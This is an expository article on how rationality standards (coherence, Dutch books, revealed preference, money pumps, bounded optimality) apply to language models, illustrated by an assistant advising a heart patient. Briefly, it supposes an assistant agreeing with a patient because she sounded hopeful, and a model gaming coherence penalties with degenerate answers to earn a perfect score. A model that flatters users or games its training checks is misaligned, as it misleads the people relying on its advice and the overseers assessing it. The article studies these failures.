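# Evaluating the Rationality of AI Systems by Logical, Epistemic, Practical, Ethical and Social Standards

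## What a standard of rationality is and which ones are applied to AI

Rationality means believing and acting for good reasons. People apply the word to persons, single beliefs and choices, institutions and, since the early days of computing, machines. Those machines are now mostly large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions, give advice and carry out tasks on a computer. People call an assistant irrational when it contradicts itself. They may also call it irrational when it sticks to a claim despite good evidence against it, fails at an easy task, or efficiently helps someone do something terrible. An assistant can have one of these faults without the others.

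Behind each complaint lies a *standard of rationality*, a norm by which people judge beliefs, choices or reasoning to be good or bad. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares such norms to yardsticks. How people in fact reason is a separate matter, and the findings are often unflattering. In a famous experiment of 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student. They asked which was more probable: that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second. It cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The norm survives the finding, much as a speed limit survives speeding. (Some psychologists draw the other moral, that a yardstick which most sensible people fail must be the wrong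 yardstick. Their quarrel with Kahneman and Tversky's followers goes by the name of the "rationality wars".)

Something can fail a norm only if the norm applies to it. A toaster that burns bread is faulty but not irrational. It is *arational*, meaning that rational norms do not apply to it, whereas an irrational person is subject to those norms and fails them. Besold and Uckelman (2018) point out in *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* that when the fifteenth-century logician Paul of Venice wrote that an opponent's reply seemed irrational to him, he did not mean that the opponent was not human. The distinction between arational and irrational is sometimes hard to draw. Biologists have studied the foraging "decisions" of slime mould, which has no brain, and it is unclear whether decision theory applies to it. Whether language models are arational is also in dispute. The Open Encyclopedia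 of Cognitive Science divides this dispute into a largely conceptual question, whether an AI system reasons or decides at all, and an empirical one, whether its outputs contradict one another.

### A patient asks for advice

Suppose a hospital offers its patients an assistant that runs on a language model. A woman with a long-standing heart complaint asks it whether to accept an operation. Going by the published trials and her records, the operation has an 80% chance of curing her and a 20% chance of leaving her worse off than she is now. Without it she stays as she is. (Real cases are messier.)

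Her question is partly about how likely the operation is to work, which is a matter of *epistemic rationality*, the rationality of belief. This covers degrees of confidence as well as yes-or-no belief. A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, and the credence that fits the trials here is 0.8. She also has to decide whether to have the operation, which is a matter of *practical rationality*, the rationality of choice and action given one's beliefs and aims. A credence alone can't settle that decision, because it also depends on how much she minds her present condition and how much she fears a worse one.

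The usual way to bring beliefs and aims together is expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, that is, of choosing good means to one's ends. The *expected utility* of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

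EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

where the p's are the probabilities of the outcomes and the u's are their values to the person choosing. According to the theory, she should take the option with the highest total.

The values come from her own preferences, by a method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Give the best outcome, a cure, the value 1, and give the worst outcome, ending up worse off, the value 0. Then offer the patient an imaginary gamble between those two, and find the chance of a cure at which she would be as content to gamble as to stay as she is. If that chance is 3/4, her present condition is worth 0.75 to her. The operation is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so she should accept. Another patient, who has arranged his life around the same complaint, might refuse to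 gamble at anything below 0.9. He should decline. Both have the same medical facts, and both choose rationally. (The numbers do not show that he is happier than she is. Each scale runs between one person's own best and worst outcomes, and nothing in the method ties the two scales together.)

This arithmetic doesn't show whether 0.8 was a sensible credence or whether the patients want sensible things, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls decision theory a minimal account of rationality.

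### Coherence and reasons

An agent is *coherent* when its beliefs, probabilities or preferences fit together, whatever their content. If the assistant puts the chance of success at 0.8 when the patient asks about success, and the chance of failure at 0.35 when she asks about failure, its answers are incoherent because they add up to 1.15 instead of 1. Seeing this error takes no knowledge of cardiology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist would disagree about which belief Ravi should drop, but they could agree that he should not hold both. Intentions can be incoherent in much the same way, as when someone intends to buy groceries today, believes that this requires getting on her bike now, and does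 not intend to get on her bike.

An assistant that put success at 0.1 and failure at 0.9 would be coherent but dangerous to the patient. It would lack *reasons-responsiveness*, which means believing and acting as the available evidence and reasons support. Similarly, a person can believe in astrology or bet her life savings on a horse without contradicting herself, but most people would still call her irrational.

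The word "available" is included to meet an objection. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, Lois has a piece of fish in front of her and doesn't know that it contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but she is hardly irrational for missing it, so rationality cannot simply mean responding correctly to reasons. Those who define rationality in terms of reasons reply that only the reasons a person's evidence makes available to her should count. On that reading, if surgeons had left deaths out of the published trials, an assistant that reported 0.8 would be mistaken but not irrational.

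Philosophers disagree about how coherence relates to reasons-responsiveness. Broome and some others use "rational" only for coherence. Most epistemologists think a person who ignores her evidence is irrational even if her beliefs are coherent. Others hold that incoherence is bad because it guarantees that at least one of the beliefs involved lacks support. One objection to this last view is that credences can be incoherent even when the evidence permits each of them. For example, the evidence about the operation might permit a credence of either 0.6 or 0.61 in success, and therefore either 0.4 or 0.39 in failure. Someone could then hold 0.61 for success and 0.4 for failure, which add up to 1.01.

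### Judging the answer or the way to it

Suppose the assistant tells the patient to accept, and accepting is right for her. It may have weighed the trials, or it may have agreed with her because she sounded hopeful. A tester who judges *outputs* looks only at the advice, while a tester who judges the *process* also looks at what led to it. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023), a survey of the field, notes that AI researchers usually judge outputs, partly because behaviour is easier to observe than reasoning. The economist Paul Samuelson made a similar choice in 1938, when he proposed to infer people's preferences from what they buy.

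*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues the opposite for language models. It calls evaluating only the finished text "a category error" and says that even a correct answer can do harm if it trains people to accept fluent writing in place of well-founded belief. The hospital would face this problem with its next patient, who sounds just as hopeful but for whom the operation is a bad idea. A wrong answer can also mislead, because it sometimes reflects a badly designed test rather than a lack of ability. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi therefore want comparisons between people and machines to allow for the constraints of each.

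### Where the standards came from

Logic is the oldest of the standards. Aristotle defined reasoning as an argument whose premises necessarily lead to a further conclusion, and Porphyry later made reason the property that separates humans from other animals. Probability theory and decision theory began in the seventeenth century. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, began in the early twentieth. Economists used these theories to describe the rational person as someone with consistent preferences who maximises utility.

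In the 1960s, psychologists began testing people against that picture, and people did badly, as they did on the Linda problem. Herbert Simon had already argued in the 1950s that people with limited time and knowledge take the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. A more recent view, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science takes from Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011), treats reasoning as a social activity. On this view, people reason mainly to argue with and persuade one another, and the most impressive rational structures, such as mathematics, science and law, grow out of public argument.

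Artificial intelligence researchers inherited all of these standards. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* sorts the field's aims into four programmes: building machines that think humanly, act humanly, think rationally or act rationally.

- **Acting humanly.** The machine would pass the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a questioner exchanges written messages and tries to tell a computer from a person.
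- **Thinking humanly.** The machine would go through the same steps as a person. Allen Newell and Simon compared the steps of their early program, the General Problem Solver, with those of people working on the same problems.
- **Thinking rationally.** The machine would draw correct inferences, as logic prescribes.
- **Acting rationally.** The machine would do whatever leads to the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. This need not involve inference: a hand that jerks back from a hot stove usually does better than one whose owner deliberates first.

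Acting rationally has been the dominant aim for most of AI's history, but Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found no unified account of what a rational agent is. Some work uses "rational" to mean choosing as a human would, some to mean reaching the optimal outcome, and some to mean reaching a good outcome as fast as possible. Russell alone distinguishes four notions. The same behavior can be rational under one definition and irrational under another. For example, a program that learns a game by trial and error will sometimes play a random move to find out what happens. The move looks irrational on its own, but it can raise the program's score over the whole course of learning.

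Tests of language models use the same mix of standards. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) separates theoretical from practical rationality and takes its questionnaires from six domains, including psychology, economics and game theory.

Besold and Uckelman think the norm of rationality in AI fundamentally describes how people reason. They argue that machines are frightening and hard to work with when nobody can follow their behaviour, so designers want a machine to "reason as we do rather than as we ought". A perfectly rational machine would almost certainly fail Turing's test. Their account fairly describes the human half of Russell and Norvig's division but fits the rational half badly, and they themselves make an exception for projects that aim at a mathematically ideal reasoner. The heart patient wants explanations she can follow, but she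 also wants an assistant that avoids the Linda mistake when reasoning about her operation.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numerical settings. In *pre-training*, developers adjust those settings until the model is good at predicting the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) across an immense body of text. Nobody writes the rules of logic or probability into it. In *post-training*, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, developers refine the model with chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, as in mathematics and code. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, the system picks one, and the process repeats. Picking a token is called *sampling*, and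 it usually involves some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. (A token's probability is different from a probability that the model writes in a sentence, such as "80%", and the two need not agree.) The *context* is the text available to the model in one conversation or task. Separate contexts share no memory unless someone supplies it, so when a patient returns the next day in a new conversation, the model may have no record of the first one. Many recent models also write a *chain of thought*, a stretch of reasoning text, before the answer. This has improved their results most on complex problems, but the text may not show how the model reached its answer.

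Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi see a paradox in how people judge language models. Developers train a model to predict text, but people judge what it writes as they would judge human speech, for correctness and coherent reasoning. A model can therefore do well at its trained task and still look irrational. This argument holds best for pre-training. Post-training that rewards correct answers has narrowed the gap between training and evaluation wherever a program can check the answer. No program can check whether a particular patient should accept an operation, and people judging a model's advice to her would look for different things depending on their standard of rationality.

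| Standard | What the assistant would have to do | What a tester would have to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Give probabilities that fit together: 0.8 for success and 0.2 for failure, however the patient words the question | The assistant's own answers |
| Success with limited resources | Give advice that leads to good results, within the time and computing power it has | How patients fare after following the advice |
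| Response to evidence and reasons | Draw the 0.8 from the trials and her records, and revise it when a new scan arrives | The medical evidence, and how much of it the assistant had |
| Moral judgement about ends | Serve her health and her wishes, and not the hospital's interest in filling its operating theatres | Which aims are acceptable for such an assistant |
| Social practice | Give reasons that she and her surgeon can question, and withdraw advice that fails under questioning | The exchange between the assistant and the people who rely on it |

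## The view that rationality is coherence among beliefs and choices

A tester can judge an assistant's coherence using only the assistant's own answers. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews develops this idea into a general method for testing language models, and so makes the strongest case for coherence as a standard of rationality.

He relies on *representation theorems*, a family of results in decision theory that all have the same form: an agent's answers satisfy certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective accounts for them. The objective may be a set of probabilities, a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) or both. It is unsurprising that an agent with such an objective obeys the axioms. The converse is more useful to a tester. When a model's answers satisfy the axioms, some perfectly rational agent could have given exactly those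 answers, so no further analysis of the same answers can fault them by that standard. An ordinary benchmark offers no such guarantee, because a model that avoids ten familiar fallacies may still commit an eleventh. (New questions can of course expose a fault that the old ones missed.)

The method also needs no answer key. A tester can use it on the heart patient's question, or on a forecast about next year, by asking the model many related questions and checking whether the answers are consistent. People get bored answering a hundred questions about imaginary shopping, but a language model can answer thousands for little money. Andrews also proposes using the size of any inconsistency as a penalty in training.

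### De Finetti's theorem on probabilities

Suppose a model puts the probability of rain tomorrow at 0.6 and, when asked separately, the probability of no rain at 0.5. If each probability is treated as a fair price, the model should be equally willing to buy or sell, for 0.60, a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. A bettor can therefore sell it the rain ticket for 0.60 and the matching no-rain ticket for 0.50. The model pays 1.10 but collects only 1, because exactly one ticket pays out, so it is certain to lose 0.10, or 0.05 per ticket. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*. If the two probabilities had added up to less than 1, the bettor would have bought both tickets from the model instead.

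Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that stated probabilities are safe from every Dutch book if and only if they all belong to a single probability distribution. If such a distribution exists, every bet at the stated prices has an average payoff of zero under it. So does every combination of bets, which means no combination can lose in every case. The proof of the converse is geometric. The model's two answers are the coordinates of a point. Certain rain is (1, 0), certain dryness is (0, 1), and the coherent answers lie on the straight line between them. The point (0.6, 0.5) lies off the line, and the direction of the shortest path from it to the line gives the stakes for the Dutch book, which are equal amounts on each ticket. The same argument works for more events, in more dimensions.

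To measure how incoherent a model is, Andrews computes the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee:

L(p) = max over b of min over ω of Σᵢ bᵢ (1ᵢ(ω) − p(Eᵢ)), subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here p(Eᵢ) is the model's probability for event i, and 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if the event happens in outcome ω and 0 if it doesn't. The stake bᵢ is positive when the bettor buys a ticket and negative when the bettor sells one to the model. The bettor looks for the stakes that make the worst result as good as possible. This is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly. Total stakes are capped because doubling every bet would double the profit. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) imposes no cap and therefore treats a Dutch book as a yes-or-no finding. In the rain example the best stakes are −½ and −½, so L = 0.05. By the duality of linear programs, L is also the smallest correction that would make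 the model coherent, which here means moving each answer by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45.

The program also catches the Linda mistake. A model that gives "feminist bank teller" a probability of 0.3 and "bank teller" 0.2 will buy a ticket on the first for 0.30 and sell a ticket on the second for 0.20. It is then down 0.10 and can never win this back, because whenever the ticket it bought pays out, the one it sold does too.

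More importantly, the program finds faults that simple spot checks miss. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to rain in Boston, 0.6 to rain in New York and 0.1 to rain in both. These pass the check that neither city's rain is less probable than rain in both. But they imply that the probability of rain in at least one city is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1, which is more than 1. The bettor can sell the model a ticket on each city's rain, buy a ticket on rain in both from it, and make at least 0.10 whatever the weather.

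In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) apply the method to forecasts about stock returns and find substantial incoherence. The method can become impractical because the number of outcomes to check can double with each new event, so twenty unrelated events would produce over a million. Andrews avoids this by having the tester start from a short list of outcomes and build the events out of them. He would also give the model one fixed role throughout a batch of questions, since it is unclear whether a model playing a cautious doctor should agree with the same model playing a gambler. But if the model changes its answer when the tester rephrases a question, that counts against it.

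A Dutch book can also exploit the way a model's forecasts change. Suppose a model assigns rain a probability of 0.6 today and considers the barometer equally likely to rise or fall overnight. It would lower the probability of rain to 0.2 after a rise and raise it to 0.8 after a fall. Those later forecasts average 0.5, but to be coherent with today's forecast they should average 0.6. A bettor sells the model a ticket today for 0.60 that pays 1 if it rains, and adds a side bet, fair by the model's own odds, that wins the bettor 0.30 if the barometer falls and loses 0.30 if it rises. In the morning the bettor buys the ticket back at the model's new price. The bettor makes 0.60 − 0.20 − 0.30 = 0.10 after a rise and 0.60 − 0.80 + 0.30 = 0.10 after a fall. According to *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026), the guaranteed profit from such a gap is at most D/(1 + D) of the model's starting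 wealth, where D is the distance between today's forecast and the average of the later ones. Here D = 0.1, so the limit is about 9%. The model's loss does not show whether either forecast was inaccurate, or which one.

### Afriat's theorem on purchases

Andrews tests preferences by looking at purchases, as Samuelson did. Suppose a model shops several times at different prices. On trip t, it faces prices pₜ and buys basket xₜ, which costs pₜ·xₜ. If another basket xₛ would have cost no more at those prices (pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ), the model has shown that it likes xₜ at least as well as xₛ, and economists call xₜ *directly revealed preferred* to xₛ. These comparisons can form chains, so if xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ, and xₛ to xᵣ, then xₜ is revealed preferred to xᵣ.

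The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference*, or GARP, adds one condition. If xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, directly or through a chain, then on the day the model bought xₛ, the basket xₜ must not have been cheaper:

pₛ·xₜ ≥ pₛ·xₛ

Otherwise the model could have bought a basket it ranked at least as high and spent the leftover money on more of some good.

For example, let apples cost 1 and oranges 2 on the first trip, and let the model buy 1 apple and 2 oranges. On the second trip the prices are the other way round, and it buys 2 apples and 1 orange. It spends 5 each time, and each time the other basket would have cost 4. Each basket is therefore revealed preferred to the other and was also the cheaper one when the model passed it over, so the axiom fails. (In plain terms, the model keeps buying more of whichever fruit is dearer.)

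Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy this axiom if and only if some utility function explains them all. The function can always be one that rises with every good and has diminishing returns. The link between the two is a set of inequalities. The purchases pass if there are numbers uₜ, for how much the model values each basket, and positive numbers λₜ, for how much it values extra money on each trip, such that for every pair of trips

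uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

In the fruit example, the first trip gives u₂ − u₁ ≤ λ₁(4 − 5), so u₂ must be lower than u₁. The second gives u₁ − u₂ ≤ λ₂(4 − 5), so u₁ must be lower than u₂, and no numbers can satisfy both conditions. When suitable numbers exist, a tester can build a utility function from them by giving any basket x the smallest of the values uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ). Many other functions would usually explain the purchases equally well.

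Almost any shopper is sometimes inconsistent, so Andrews wants a score as well as a verdict. Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index* provides one by shrinking the budgets. A comparison counts only when the rejected basket would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the model spent, and the index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear (strictly, the upper limit of such values). The index is 1 for a consistent shopper and 0.8 in the fruit example, where the rejected baskets cost 4 out of the 5 spent.

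An inconsistent model can also score 1. Suppose apples and oranges each cost 1 and the model buys 2 apples. It could have bought 2 oranges for the same money, so the apples are revealed preferred to the oranges. On a second trip, apples cost 1 and oranges cost 2, and the model buys 2 oranges for 4. It could have bought 2 apples for only 2, so its choices violate the axiom. Yet if the first budget shrinks by any amount, the 2 oranges no longer fit within it and the first comparison disappears, so the index stays at 1. Andrews proves that random prices solve this problem, provided that the model spends its whole budget and treats each trip separately, because exact ties then have probability zero. Other indices add up the money that a trader could extract from the model. They avoid this problem but can jump when a purchase changes slightly, which is awkward for training.

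The result also depends on the prices and budgets the tester chooses. If the tester keeps prices fixed and only raises the budget from trip to trip, a model that spends everything cannot fail, whatever it buys. A perfect score is informative only if the model had a real chance of making inconsistent choices.

### Echenique and Saito's theorem on beliefs and preferences together

A model could pass both tests and still fail to connect its beliefs to its choices. This connection can be tested on a model that buys claims on states of the world, such as one that pays 1 if it rains and another that pays 1 if it is sunny. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito proved a theorem in 2015 that covers this case. They ask whether one set of probabilities and one utility function for money, with diminishing returns, can explain everything the model buys.

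Suppose a rain claim costs 2 and a sunshine claim costs 1, and the model buys 3 rain claims and 2 sunshine claims. Someone for whom extra money has diminishing value would buy more of the more expensive claim only if they thought rain was at least twice as likely as sunshine. On another occasion, both claims cost 1, and the model buys 1 rain claim and 2 sunshine claims, which would make sense for the same person only if they thought sunshine was at least as likely as rain. No single probability of rain fits both purchases. Afriat's test would not detect this inconsistency, because the model spent only 3 on the second occasion, when its first purchase would have cost 5, so it never turned down the first purchase when it could afford it.

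The axiom extends this reasoning to longer chains of purchases. It compares cases in which the model held more of one claim than of another, arranged so that every state and every shopping trip appears equally often on both sides. The unknown probabilities then cancel out, leaving a product of price ratios that must not exceed 1. In the example the product is 2, which violates the axiom. As with the other two theorems, passing is necessary and sufficient. The beliefs in this test are inferred from the model's purchases, so a model could pass and still state quite different probabilities when asked.

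### Money pumps and what the theorems leave out

Writers on AI safety have often drawn a much bolder conclusion from representation theorems: any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will throw away things it values, so sufficiently advanced AI will maximise expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem states this. The best-known one, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

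- **Completeness.** Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes A at least as well as B, and B at least as well as C, it likes A at least as well as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which of them it prefers.
- **Continuity.** No outcome is so good or so bad that it outweighs every difference in probability.

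This theorem does not concern exploitation or loss. De Finetti's theorem does concern sure loss, but it restricts only probabilities, not preferences. Andrews can accept all of this, because he uses the theorems to detect incoherence, not to predict that incoherent models will lose money. But he still has to explain why breaking an axiom is irrational if an agent can do so without losing anything.

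The usual answer is a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a newly appointed professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A, because the contracts trade off prestige against salary. The professor holds A. A corrupt dean charges $20 to swap it for C, $20 more to swap C for B, and $20 more to swap B for A. The professor then holds A again but has $60 less.

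A professor who foresaw these swaps would refuse one of them, but Gustafsson has a version that works on people with foresight. The dean announces three offers in advance. The professor can first pay a small fee to keep A. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer to swap A for B, and if the professor refuses that too, to swap A for C. The professor reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take C because they prefer it to A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the professor would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus a small fee. Since the professor prefers A to B, they pay the fee, although refusing all three offers would have kept A for free.

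Thornley has no quarrel with this argument against going round in circles. His main target is completeness.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Someone choosing between a job near her parents and a job abroad that she has trained for might prefer neither. If she were indifferent, an extra €50 a year for one job would make her prefer it. If it doesn't, she has a *preferential gap*, which violates completeness. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists several decision theorists who have refused to treat completeness as a requirement of rationality, among them Leonard Savage, who devised one of the standard sets of axioms for expected utility.

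Because of the gap, she may swap A for B, and later swap B for the job near her parents at €50 less. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with a worse version of the job she started with. Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Under this policy, she would keep B after giving up A for it. She never has to act against a preference to follow the policy, provided her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming and can plan for them. But she still has the gap, so no utility function represents her preferences.

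Suppose the fruit shopper ranks one basket above another only when the first contains at least as much of both fruits and more of one, and leaves all other pairs unranked. Then neither trip went against its preferences, because it could not afford a basket it ranked above the one it bought. Afriat's test fails it anyway. A choice test records what an agent picks, and *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) contrasts these revealed preferences with the psychological ones behind them, which can have gaps. But the test did detect real waste. The shopper spent 10 over the two trips and got 3 apples and 3 oranges. For the same money it could have bought 3 apples and 1 orange on the first trip and 1 apple and 3 oranges on the second, making 4 of each. It could have avoided the waste by planning both trips together, without deciding how many apples an orange is worth.

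Gustafsson thinks that planning ahead does not protect agents with preferential gaps from money pumps. In his pump, an agent who holds A receives four offers in turn. The series ends when the agent accepts one of the first three offers or gives either answer to the fourth. In this example, A−1 is A after a fee of 1, and fees this small never close the gap between A and B.

| Offer | What refusing could lead to | What the agent does |
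|---|---|---|
| 1. Accept A−1 | A−2 or B | Accepts, since A−2 is worse than A−1 and B is no better |
| 2. Accept A−2 | B | Either, since there is a gap |
| 3. Accept B | A or B−1 | Accepts, since B−1 is worse than B and A is no better |
| 4. Accept B−1 | A | Either, since there is a gap |

The reasoning starts at the bottom row and works up. It uses a principle of precaution, which says that an agent should not pass up a sure thing if it might then permissibly end up with something worse and could not end up with anything better. The agent pays 1 at the first offer and keeps A, which it could have kept without paying.

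The natural reply is that the agent could plan to refuse all four offers and then do so. Gustafsson considers a rule close to Thornley's, on which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to deviate. He grants that his argument would fail if rationality required following this rule, but he denies that it does, because he thinks the merits of a choice depend only on what the agent can still get. At the fourth offer, the agent can no longer get B. It has no preference between A and B−1, so Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in taking B−1, whatever the agent planned earlier.

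His view of the fourth offer is plausible, but an agent that reliably keeps A at that point isn't irrational either. If it knows it will do so, it has little reason to pay at the first offer. Gustafsson answers that the precaution applies even to an agent certain of its later choice, because choosing otherwise would still have been permissible. This supports a claim about what rationality demands, but it gives much less support to the prediction about advanced AI, since an agent disposed to keep to its plans will not lose money even if it is permitted to abandon them.

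Petersen supports this with proofs in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. If an agent has gaps in its preferences but no cycles, and follows a rule like Thornley's, it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even under uncertainty. Critics suspect that such an agent would gradually fill in its gaps until it behaved like an ordinary utility maximiser. Petersen replies with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it still doesn't prefer hay. When the agent meets options it had never considered, some gaps may effectively close, and Petersen proves a limit on how many.

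On balance, money pumps make a good case against cyclic preferences and a weaker one against gaps. Other arguments against gaps don't use money pumps. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) derives a conflict from general principles about when one gamble is better than another, though it grants that some rankings of infinite outcomes have to be incomplete or impossible to write down. The dispute also affects how to read Andrews's tests, because Thornley's policy requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, and a language model that answers each shopping question in a separate context cannot do this. If the model's preferences have gaps, it may fail Afriat's test for the same reason as the fruit shopper, so failure would not show that its preferences are cyclic.

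### Ambiguity, and coherent agents with terrible aims

Andrews acknowledges the choices built into his tests. Expected utility rules out *ambiguity aversion*, the preference for known risks over unknown ones, which some people would welcome in a medical assistant. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, describe a patient who can have a well-studied procedure with exactly a 50% chance of success, or one of two new procedures. All anyone knows about the new procedures' odds is that exactly one of the two would work. Many people would prefer the studied procedure to either new one. But the new procedures' chances of success add up to 100%, so at least one must be 50% or more, and no single set of probabilities is consistent with the preference. Andrews points to weaker axioms that allow this preference, for example by letting an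 agent judge each option by the worst probabilities that seem reasonable.

Elga and Gustafsson argue that someone who prefers bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds can end up paying to avoid free information. Suppose she would rather bet on a fair coin landing heads than on there being life on some distant planet, and would also rather bet against heads than against life. Someone then offers to tell her whether the two claims match, meaning that both are true or both are false. If they match, the two bets in each pair pay the same, so she has no reason to prefer the coin. If they don't match, betting on heads is the same as betting against life, and betting on life is the same as betting against heads. If she still prefers betting on heads to betting on life, she must therefore now prefer betting against life to betting against heads. So for at least one pair of bets, her preference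 for the coin would disappear or reverse whichever answer she got. Foreseeing this, she would pay a small fee to avoid the information and keep her bet. Elga and Gustafsson add that the case for calling her irrational is incomplete until someone shows that agents with the supposedly rational preferences avoid such money pumps.

Andrews makes a larger concession when he writes that "coherence is not enough". An agent can satisfy every axiom of expected utility while its probabilities bear no relation to the evidence and its utility function ranks suffering above health. Such an agent would get full marks on his tests. So would a model that had learned to treat the first outcome on every list as certain and to spend every budget on the first item in the shop. A model trained only on the penalties he proposes could reach a perfect score that way, so Andrews wants them used alongside other training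 signals, such as human feedback and checks of forecasts against actual outcomes.

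## The view that rationality is success with limited resources

A model that treats the first outcome on every list as certain can pass Andrews's tests and still be useless to the heart patient. Some researchers therefore judge a system by how well it does its task, given its time, information and computing power. On this view, coherence matters only to the extent that it helps the system do the task. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian give priority to what an agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all". They also want a standard that a real machine could meet, since an unattainable one gives designers little guidance.

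### Russell's four notions

Suppose a machine sorts letters by their handwritten postcodes. A new letter arrives every six seconds, and the machine jams if it hasn't finished with the last one. It can run one of four rules:

| Rule | Time per letter | Share of letters sorted correctly, if there is time |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 |
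| Exact | 12 seconds | 1 |

The exact rule is the most accurate, but both it and the slow rule jam the machine. The medium rule does best, although it gets half the letters wrong. Russell's four notions of rationality differ in how they apply to this case.

- **Perfect rationality.** At every moment the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. A perfect sorter would choose the best bin instantly. No real machine can do this, because calculation takes time.
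- **Calculative rationality.** The agent eventually finds the choice that would have been best when it began calculating. The exact rule does this. A chess program of this kind would find the right move but, as Russell and Subramanian remark, might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
- **Bounded rationality.** The agent settles for an option that is good enough, as Herbert Simon proposed.
- **Bounded optimality.** The agent runs the best program that its machine can run. For the sorter, that is the medium rule.

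Russell and Subramanian's own list has *metalevel rationality* in place of Simon's notion. A metalevel-rational agent picks the most worthwhile calculation for each decision. The trouble is that picking a calculation also takes time, and it is often harder than the original decision. Bounded optimality avoids this problem by comparing whole programs:

best program = the l in L_M that maximises V(l) = Σ p(E) U(l, M, E)

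Here M is the machine and L_M is the set of programs it can run. Each E is an environment the machine might face, p(E) is the probability of E, and U is the utility of everything that happens when program l runs in E. A perfectly rational agent would maximise the same sum by choosing from all conceivable behaviour, including behaviour that no program could produce in time.

The best program depends on the environment and the machine. If the six-second limit is removed but each second lowers the score by 0.08, the slow rule scores highest, with 0.7 − 0.56 = 0.14, against 0.10 for the medium rule and 0.04 for the exact one. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the first ten seconds, the slow rule finishes in time for 30% of letters and scores 0.21 on average, while the medium rule scores 0.25. On a machine three times as fast, the exact rule would take four seconds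 and score highest under the original six-second limit.

The definition gives no method for finding the best program. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs. At least one of them would have the best expected results in tournament chess, but nobody knows which. Nobody can say, either, how well the best possible program on the same hardware would have advised the heart patient. In practice, testers compare a model with other models, with people or with a pass mark.

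### Satisficing and simple rules

Simon called settling for a good-enough option *satisficing*. The agent sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that reaches it. Someone selling a car might accept the first offer of at least €5,000 without estimating what later buyers would pay. This saves effort, but the result depends on the level, because a seller who sets it at only €500 is also satisficing. Russell and Subramanian think Simon's work describes real decision-makers well but gives no general method for designing a good one.

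The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others argue that simple rules, or *heuristics*, can be accurate as well as quick in the right environment. One example is *tallying*, which counts the points for and against an option and gives each the same weight. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report that tallying works well in many settings and carries over to new problems. One reason is that equal weights, unlike carefully fitted ones, cannot reflect the quirks of a small set of past cases.

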